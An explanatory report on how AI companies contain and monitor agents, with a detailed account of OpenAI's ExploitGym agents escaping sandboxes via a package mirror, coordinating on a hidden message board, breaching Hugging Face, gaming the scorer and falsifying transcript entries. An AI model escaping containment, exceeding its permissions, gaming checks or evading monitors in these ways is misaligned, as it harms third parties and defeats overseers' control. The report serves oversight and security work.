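Some actions are too dangerous for one person or agent to take alone. Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to a model in May 2025. They require employees who need access to model weights to identify themselves with a physical security key, explain why they need access, and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic explained in its ASL-3 report that these controls make a thief who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights.

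This assumes that the second person is honest and pays attention. Attention is hard to sustain. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users to approve each potentially risky step. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less carefully they looked. Requests for access to weights should be much rarer, so reviewers may take more care, but human approval is still best saved for the few actions that need it. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, the number of approval requests fell by 84%.

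A company can block some actions outright. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a cluster that rejects any attempt by an agent to delete a running program and returns an error message with instructions to propose a change to the configuration files instead. Someone can then review the proposed change before it takes effect.

### Limits on outbound data

Anthropic's ASL-3 report describes a selection of more than 100 new controls. One, which Anthropic considers unusual and experimental, limits how fast data can leave the environments where weights are stored. Anthropic called its first version preliminary. The goal was a limit so low that even an attacker who had broken into many of the company's systems would find it very hard to copy the weights before someone noticed.

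A thief could copy the hypothetical two-terabyte model in almost two days at 100 megabits per second. A lower limit of, for example, one megabyte per second would extend that to about 23 days. This would give the security team more time to notice the unusual traffic, cut the connection and cancel the thief's access, although the same limit would hardly delay the theft of smaller files.

| What leaves (sizes are illustrative) | Size | Time at one megabyte per second |
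|---|---|---|
| A password or access key | 100 bytes | 0.0001 seconds |
| Notes on a new training method | 10 kilobytes | 0.01 seconds |
| A store of source code | 1 gigabyte | 17 minutes |
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 23 days |

The limit has to cover all routes together. If a thief could use ten connections at one megabyte per second each, the copying would take little more than two days instead of 23. A thief who used only a tenth of the allowance to avoid attention would need almost eight months, by which time the company might have a better model. RAND's benchmark for SL5 is far stricter, at 50 gigabytes a month. Copying two terabytes at that rate would take 40 months.

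*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the appeal of this defence. If only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than ten gigabytes by any method, so the defenders do not have to predict the attack.

But the company must also send data out to serve its customers. If a million people each received ten words a second from a model, at about six bytes per word, the answers would take 60 megabytes per second. At that rate, two terabytes of stolen weights could leave in about nine hours. Text usually compresses much more than weights do, so if the company compressed its answers to a tenth of their size and lowered the limit on outgoing data to match, the theft would take almost four days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests letting the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which would write the full text for the user.

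Another approach is to check outgoing data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message an inference server sends correspond to a request from outside, so that nothing inside can start sending data on its own. Anthropic has since built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. Such a check could make it harder to pass off stolen data as ordinary answers.

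Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the SL5 standard's hardware limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs to send. To save capacity, they suggest removing the model's chain of thought from its answers before the answers leave the protected area. If a company did this, its monitor would have to run inside that area to read the chain of thought.

Anthropic still had its data limits in 2026. Its February risk report said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than the 2025 goal. A security researcher's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the limits were among ten listed controls, and that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them. Anthropic's descriptions of the limits do not give the rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether copying the weights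 would take hours or months. The ASL-3 protections also do not cover states that use new methods of attack or sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

### Usefulness against isolation

An agent with no files, packages or network access can do little harm, but it can't do much work either. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now gives such access routinely because this makes its developers more productive.

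An agent fixing a fault in a web application might need the source code, a software library, a page of documentation and a test database. If it gets these from services it can contact, each service is a possible way out of its environment. The company could instead supply a copy of the code, install the library in advance, save the page and fill the database with invented records. But someone has to do this for every kind of task, and the agent will get stuck whenever they have forgotten something.

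Anthropic has found that when a task is impossible or its target is offline, agents often look for another way to finish, which makes them more likely to go beyond what they are allowed to do. It therefore asks outside testers to confirm, before they start, that each task can be solved. A company that tightens a sandbox without checking that tasks can still be solved may give the agent more reason to try to get out.

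The connecting software needs particular care. In Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation tools worked, but the company's own program for enforcing Cowork's allowlist failed. Customers can rarely judge such details. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account because makers of sandboxes seldom document them thoroughly, and without documentation "it's hard to know how much I can trust them".

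Reliability, like usefulness, can be a reason to loosen containment. At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside its virtual machine, and the product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness outside and left only code execution inside. It judged the effect on security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still restricts the code that Claude runs.

An air gap is one of the strictest forms of containment, and Anthropic described it in 2025 as a possible later step. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in May 2026 the company doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but these lacked matching physical security. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The roadmap does not give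 the size of the slowdown.

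## How are AI agents monitored while they work?

Containment always leaves an agent some access, and monitoring is how a company finds out what the agent does with it.

Most of the public information about how AI companies monitor their agents comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes them as the only companies its researchers knew of that had published anything about their offline monitoring. By that account, Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing on it, but the statement dates from June 2026 or earlier, and either company may have done so since.

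### Infrastructure records and transcripts

Infrastructure monitoring records activity on machines and networks, including which addresses a computer contacts, who logs in and from where, which programs start, and when an account gains new privileges. Transcript monitoring covers the agent's session.

In the earlier example of an agent that uses a colleague's password to change a failing test, the infrastructure log shows the colleague's account logging in from an unfamiliar machine. Security software may flag the login, but it looks much the same as the colleague using a new computer. The agent's transcript shows where the password came from.

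Transcripts have gaps too. If an agent starts a program that keeps running after the session ends, only the infrastructure log will show what the program does. Infrastructure monitoring also covers human intruders, who leave no transcript.

Anthropic gathers security logs from across its systems in one place and searches them automatically for anomalies. In a security drive that began in April 2026, it also extended its monitoring of individual machines to detect unexpected behaviour as it happens. OpenAI was still improving its collection and monitoring of security logs in August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

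### One session, from log to shutdown

Monitoring starts with logging, because a company cannot review what it has not recorded. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee's AI use was neither logged nor covered by offline monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

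Next, another AI model reads the transcript. Anthropic described two such monitors in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. One reads only the agent's reasoning and the action it chose. The other also reads the prompt, which includes the user's instructions and earlier parts of the session. In the password example, either monitor might detect the agent's plan to use the colleague's account, but only the second could check whether the user had permitted it.

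A login command may not reveal why an agent is logging in, but the agent's chain of thought may state the purpose. Reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The monitor may not need to be as capable as the agent. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), GPT-4o effectively monitored a stronger model, o3-mini, for reward hacking in programming tasks. The agents in that study were much less capable than today's, and the method works only as long as models write down what they are really doing.

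By August 2026, OpenAI had added monitoring of its models' internal activity, which provides evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. Detectors called activation classifiers check this activity for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the one before. These investigators examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

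The full sequence of steps matters because a long session can go wrong without any single step looking wrong. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company learned this from a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. After the model circumvented restrictions during internal use, OpenAI withdrew it and built a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. The user is well placed to recognise a false alarm, but also wants the task finished. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

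Automated review produces far more flags than people can read, so the next step is filtering. In April, a second filtering stage at Anthropic discarded about 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts. The company then used hierarchical summarisation, which it had developed to detect misuse of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can see the overall pattern before opening individual records.

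Filters can also discard reports of real problems. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by accident. The first stage of monitoring flagged both incidents, but the pipeline escalated neither to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focuses on more dangerous behaviour.

People at Anthropic review about 50 sessions a week. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most about one in a million. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the paper infers from the company's own reporting that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 sessions went to a person.

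The reviewer must decide whether a flag is real and how serious it is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each message to a reviewer state what is at stake, ask a question that can be answered in one line, list the options with a recommendation, and explain why the system cannot decide by itself. This is meant to keep engineers from learning to ignore the messages. The person responsible must also have the power to reject the work or demand more evidence.

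Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. It found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

If the reviewer confirms the problem, the company escalates it. At Anthropic, staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal Slack and then decide how much effort to put into it. A rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident may get little attention. After a serious failure, the company expects to reverse the damage, search for similar actions, patch the weakness and adjust training. People do most of this work, some of it face to face, which makes it harder for a model to interfere. Anthropic had not tested how well these investigations work, and thought they might miss subtle misbehaviour. OpenAI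 pages its safety, security and research teams about the most serious alarms, under rules it introduced after July.

Shutting down an agent takes more than ending its session. In the password example, staff would also have to change the stolen password, stop any programs the agent had left running, and restore the original test.

### Offline monitoring and blocking review

Most of the pipeline just described is offline, but companies also use blocking review. After several test models reached real systems in 2026, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the command before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

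The check can also come later, as long as it comes before any harm is done. An agent may write any code in its sandbox if somebody reviews the change before it enters shared code. Anthropic also runs automatic tests at this point. For example, if two machines are not supposed to exchange network traffic, a test checks that they still cannot.

Some monitoring runs alongside the agent and can stop it partway through. OpenAI offers this to companies that build agents on its models. *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that an action may be complete before the system detects a problem, and that stopping the conversation does not undo the action. The automatic stop works only for some types of request, and for others the system sends an alert at most.

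| | Offline monitoring | Blocking review |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A harmful action takes effect, and staff may learn of it minutes or months later | The agent waits for each check, but a harmful action that the check catches never takes effect |
| Cost | The company can review a sample and use slow, thorough models | Every action of a risky type needs a fast check, and false alarms interrupt useful work |
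| Evidence | The whole session, including what happened afterwards | The session up to that action |
| Harm it can prevent | Damage that builds up slowly or that staff can reverse | Irreversible damage too, such as leaked data |

Companies do not block everything suspicious because checking each action slows the agent and checkers sometimes block harmless actions. In a hypothetical session of 500 actions, a two-second check on each would add about 17 minutes. If the checker wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless actions, the chance of at least one wrongful block would be 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. A blocking filter therefore has to flag far fewer actions than an offline monitor, so it will usually miss more harmful ones. At the rate Anthropic reported for August, one blocked decision in 47,000, about 1% of 500-action sessions would be interrupted.

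Requiring human approval for every step would be even slower. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. They also note that blocking filters generally stop single actions, so an agent can then look for another way to do the same thing. Ending the task at the first serious block, as Anthropic's test classifier does, prevents this, but it also means that a false alarm can end a legitimate task.

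Blocking is therefore best kept for actions that staff could not reverse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends placing human checks where a person can still change the outcome. If an action becomes irreversible when the code goes live, a check after that can only record what happened.

### Four measures of a monitor

Four numbers describe how well a monitoring system works.

| Measure | Definition |
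|---|---|
| Catch rate | The share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, among those it reviews |
| False-alarm rate | The share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags, among those it reviews |
| Coverage | The share of all agent activity that the monitor reviews |
| Detection delay | The time between a harmful action and the moment someone at the company notices it |

A monitor with a high catch rate can still miss most harmful sessions if it reviews few sessions. If it catches 90% of the harmful sessions it reviews but reviews a random quarter of all sessions, it will catch about 22% of the harmful ones.

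Coverage is harder to calculate when a company samples parts of a session. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the monitor that reads prompts checked 25% of exchanges in which a common type of coding agent took a consequential action, and 0.2% of most other internal agent traffic. If a session contains ten exchanges and each is selected independently, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is about 94% (1 − 0.75^10) at the higher rate and about 2% at the lower rate. Each prompt usually includes earlier parts of the session, so reading one exchange can reveal what happened before it.

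Both companies widened their coverage in August. Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. Until then, it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. For models at least as capable as its Sol model, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools. For the stronger Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

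Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another 2.5 hours. A faster monitor would have made little difference, because almost nine-tenths of the total time passed after the review began.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to outside systems during a test in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. It found the case while searching roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

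A sudden surge of flags would also lengthen the delay. In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, a team that reviews 50 sessions a week faces 5,000 flags, which would take about two years to clear. A company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency, but they would need enough technical knowledge to judge the sessions.

### Why most alarms are false

Because serious misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents complete 10 million sessions, of which 100 are seriously harmful. A monitor that reviews every session, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

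- The monitor flags 100 × 0.9 = 90 harmful sessions and misses 10.
- It also flags 9,999,900 × 0.001, or about 10,000, harmless sessions.
- Of roughly 10,090 alarms, 90 are real, which is just under 0.9%.

A reviewer could open 100 flagged sessions and find nothing wrong in any of them. The 0.1% false-alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms from almost 10 million harmless sessions, and there are only 100 harmful sessions to catch.

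Anthropic reported that in April both of its first-stage monitors flagged around 1% of ordinary internal traffic. Nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless, so at the same rate the example would produce about 100,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

This is why the filtering stage exists, but it can also discard real alarms. Suppose a filter removes 95% of the 10,000 false alarms but keeps only 80% of the 90 real ones. Reviewers then receive about 500 false alarms and 72 real ones, so almost 13% are real. However, the whole system's catch rate has fallen from 90% to 72%. A team that reads 50 sessions a week would need more than 11 weeks to read them all, so the result also depends on which sessions the software ranks first.

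A monitor's accuracy is also hard to measure when harm is rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking flagged cases to estimate false alarms and sampling unflagged cases to estimate misses. Checking flagged cases is straightforward, but in the example the 10 missed sessions are spread among almost 10 million unflagged ones, so a reviewer choosing at random would have to read about a million to find one. Companies therefore rely on synthetic attacks to estimate the catch rate, although GovAI considers the published results insufficient for outsiders to judge the whole pipeline.

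### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated in August that its wider monitoring takes "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the computation a model does to produce output. If agents used $10 million worth of inference, monitoring them would cost about another $2 million. The percentage applies only to the work OpenAI monitors, not to all of the company's computing, and it varies substantially between types of training and testing. OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra computation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

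Reviewing sessions in stages reduces the computation needed for monitoring. Suppose a thorough review takes half as much computation as the session itself. Reviewing every session this way would add 50%. If a simple check that adds 1% runs on every session and flags 2% of them for thorough review, the total falls to 1% + (0.02 × 50%) = 2%. However, a harmful session that passes the simple check never gets a thorough review.

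Investigating an incident afterwards can also be expensive. METR and Redwood Research used AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries from the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that model usage for the analysis cost roughly $400,000 and that the visit to the company grew from two planned days to six.

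## What does the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. No other containment failure has such a full public record. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page study (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, still ranks the intrusion as the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found from its models.

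### The environment as designed

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR and Redwood study, found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

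Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. But all the sandboxes could contact the internet-connected package mirror described earlier, an internal copy of JFrog's package service, Artifactory. Many jobs logged in to the mirror with the same credential.

A single program, Artifactory, therefore separated the agents both from the internet and from one another. It was poorly suited to separating the agents from one another. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, JFrog did not design Artifactory to keep its users' activity apart, and an agent with only the permissions needed to install packages could leave traces that other agents could read.

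### The warnings OpenAI missed

On May 12, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed for its task. It left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents came across such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI found that this required no hacking, because the shared credential already allowed agents to write files.

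By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw to make Artifactory send web requests for them, which gave them internet access. On June 26, they used a privilege escalation flaw to become administrators of the service. OpenAI's staff noticed something three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident still did not know about the board |
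| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken over Artifactory at administrator level | OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the service. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7 |

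The first sighting came 46 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face, and the June 27 alert 14 days before. Better detection would not have helped much on June 27, because the responders had correctly worked out what the agents were doing. They knew enough to stop the run but decided to let it continue.

The July 5 response was more thorough, but it treated the problem as a software flaw. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), an account of the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Rebuilding Artifactory also wiped the message board, but it could not change the research model, which had been trained while the board and the internet access were available. If the model had learned from that training to look for such routes, it would look for another when one was closed.

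In its technical report on these weeks, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". "Should have" fits the facts better, because the sandbox was there to prevent disallowed internet access.

### From the package service to Hugging Face

The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, an agent reached an outside website through the rebuilt Artifactory. By the end of that day, agents had set up a new message board using folder names.

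On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The second then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It reached the internet through another flaw in Artifactory instead. The network controls had worked as intended, but the agent could still reach a less protected service that was allowed to go online.

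On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. At 04:38 the next morning, a Hugging Face server returned internal data, including credentials, through a flaw that disclosed private files. By 16:07, agents were using a code-injection flaw to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They went from one such foothold to administrator-level access across several computing clusters in under 13 hours.

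By July 13, the agents had run code on 41 production servers, taken full control of at least one, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's code, but nobody merged it. In the process, they used other organisations' systems, including an application that a customer ran on the cloud service Modal.

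The attack had largely subsided before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including some of the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

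The alert that led OpenAI to the answer came at 12:03 on July 19, and it concerned OpenAI's own systems. A security tool had noticed unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents were by then attacking the company's research infrastructure, and they continued after the alert:

- At 14:43, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security monitoring tool itself.
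- At 15:59, they used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take control of the machine that Artifactory ran on.
- At 16:48, they created a new administrator account.
- At 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert, responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs.

On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach. Its investigators had also found the same outside storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Nine days after the first data had leaked, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the breach. It said so publicly on July 21.

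OpenAI describes the July 19 attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, this alert would not have come. The server name in Hugging Face's evidence might still have led investigators to OpenAI, but perhaps not as soon.

Cleanup was also difficult. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 areas of Artifactory that agents had used for messages. In a separate run on July 19, agents based on another unreleased model found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. It then found one more copy still in use and shut it down on July 29.

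### Why the agents kept going

The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700).

Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. That would be more than the 198 unsolved tasks, possibly because models sometimes found the flag by another route. An agent that follows the rules still cannot solve a task if the specified flaw cannot be exploited.

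Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board. OpenAI values persistence because hard problems require it, but an agent that never gives up on a broken task will eventually run out of permitted approaches.

Training seems to have made this worse. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent found a weakness in the test setup, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later searched its records and found that this kind of probing had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents were about as common overall as before, but more serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply.

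OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) argues that none of these is unusual. The events of May support this objection, although the scale of the July attack was new. In May, an agent with a blocked task similarly kept trying, found a shared service and asked other agents for help. OpenAI's agents also used an outside wiki as a message board, as Fortune (2026) reported in September.

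*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated some of these conditions experimentally. When no rule forbade messages, agents began coordinating on a shared message board after a single line in a configuration file mentioned it. But no agent shared an access key there, because none of the 233 agents that held one opened the board. The experiment therefore reproduced the first step of the July events but not the spread of credentials. That first step was also easier than in July, when the agents had to discover the board themselves.

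### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares their accounts. Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions, but its companion post is closer to the METR and Redwood account.

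The evidence for the scorer explanation is strong. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, so they hardly needed solutions any more. But their instructions warned that they would fail if they used anything other than the specified flaw, and they had read a paper about ExploitGym that described a check for this. They concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject the flag.

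OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have submitted the flag and received full marks, so days of hacking did not improve the score. Hiding the solutions better would probably not have prevented the attack, because most of the agents already had an answer and were looking for a way to make it appear honest.

### How 1,200 agents worked together

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym starting July 7. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had used the main message board by July 13. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

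Most agents never found the board, but of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. An agent that saw a way into Hugging Face could post it, and hundreds of others could then use it.

The agents also divided up the work. One agent, which had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget, took over the founder's notes and began to direct others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own results but might help the group learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached goals that a single agent could not have reached, however long it ran.

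The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Another agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after a peer posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A company that lets one copy of a model approve another copy's actions has to make sure that agents cannot mistake a peer's message for real permission.

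### Which records did the agents alter?

Many agents tried to change their transcripts because they expected the automatic scorer to read them. At least 20% of the agents in the METR and Redwood dataset showed a clear interest in doing so. OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents mainly targeted the scorer and seldom tried to deceive people.

The two accounts appear to conflict over whether the agents affected the logs. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), where the command or result shown did not match what had happened on the machine.

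Part of the conflict comes from confusing different records. In a summary of the study, Greenblatt (2026) explains that agents changed some logs they could reach, but the transcripts did not come from those logs.

| Record | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Log files inside an agent's own container | Agents edited some of them, with no effect on the transcripts |
| New entries in the transcripts | Agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases found were small, obvious tests |
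| Older entries in the transcripts | Agents tried to erase or rewrite them. The investigators found no success between July 7 and 13 but could not rule it out |
| The message board | Agents tried to change or delete messages. The investigators found no success, but their copy dates from July 20, after agents had gained administrator access |

OpenAI's statement is therefore consistent with the evidence on the first row and, as far as anyone can tell, the third, but it is harder to reconcile with the evidence on the second. Wijk and colleagues think that a model checking for cheating would probably have read transcripts like the ones they received, which contained false entries. OpenAI may have meant that nobody changed a record after the system stored it, may have been referring to a separate log, or may not have observed the cases that the outside investigators found, and it is unclear from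 its report which explanation is right.

A monitor that reads only commands and results could miss the real action whether an agent edits a stored record or causes the system to store a false one. In July, a monitor would have had other evidence, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their chain of thought and the transcript showed the preparations for falsifying a record. A safer design would also record each command at a point the agent cannot control, so that investigators could compare that copy with the stored record.

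### OpenAI's fixes

OpenAI's plan of action covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response. The main measures correspond closely to what went wrong.

| Failure | Announced fix |
|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Technical controls keep high-risk jobs off the internet, whether directly or through another service. OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment |
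| Agents broke out of containers | High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with one layer of network rules at the sandbox and another, independent layer around the cluster |
| Monitors of the agents' reasoning did not cover these tests | The wider monitoring rules described earlier now cover tests like these |
| Staff saw warnings but let the tests continue | For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
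| Stopping the runs took hours | New tools will find and stop tests by type of job, agent or task. The eventual goal is automatic shutdown for severe cases |

The network changes are probably more important than the virtual machines. The sandbox was already inside a virtual machine on July 9, but an agent still got online through Artifactory. Taking control of the virtual machine was not enough by itself. Other shared services could give agents internet access too, so OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the ones that sandboxes can still reach.

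Stricter isolation can also make more tasks impossible, which gives agents more reason to look for a way out. OpenAI is trying to deal with this in training by rewarding agents that recognise a broken task and stop or ask for help.

OpenAI could have avoided the gap in monitoring. It had a reason to turn off the filters that block hacking, since they would have distorted the measurement, but reading the transcripts during or after the test would not have changed any agent's score. The company was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs in this way.

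OpenAI also tested the instructions and software that accompany its models in public products. Preliminary results indicate that these could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that some of the protection customers get would have been useful in the laboratory. Relying on that protection alone would be risky, because even a hundredfold reduction leaves some attempts when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, and one success can spread to the rest through a message board.

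The 30-minute rule addresses the mistake of June 27. Previously, responders could confirm that agents were misbehaving and still let the test continue. The rule now requires a pause after a confirmed alarm, but only if the alarm is classed as one of the most serious. In August, OpenAI was still deciding which behaviours and security signals belonged in each category, and an alert about network scanning could end up in a lower one.

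The events of July 19 show how much time the rule might save. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Counting from 12:03, staff would have had to order a pause by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

The order also has to take effect quickly. In the September incident described earlier, OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop a run after a person began reviewing it. If a review of the July agents had started at 12:33 and stopping them had taken just as long, they would have kept running until 15:03 and still had time to read the secrets. Therefore, the shutdown tools, which OpenAI was still developing in August, matter as much as the rule.

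### Would the newer monitoring have caught it in time?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it had in August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the leak at 04:38 on July 11, the page would have had to go out before 04:38 on July 10.

By then, there was plenty for a monitor to detect. The first internet access came more than three days before the leak, and the takeover of the virtual machine came on July 9. Agents wrote openly about cheating, about other agents' messages and about ways to get online. The monitor would not have had to catch every agent. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. If a monitor had an independent 5% chance of catching each one, its chance of catching at least one would have been 1 − 0.95^53, or about 93%. The real figure could be lower,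 because copies of one model tend to write in similar ways, so a monitor that misses one may miss many.

But OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, after its researchers had used findings from the investigation to improve the monitor's ability to recognise the behaviour in this incident. A good result on the same incident shows that the monitor can recognise this attack, but it is much less certain how it would have done against an attack that nobody had yet studied.

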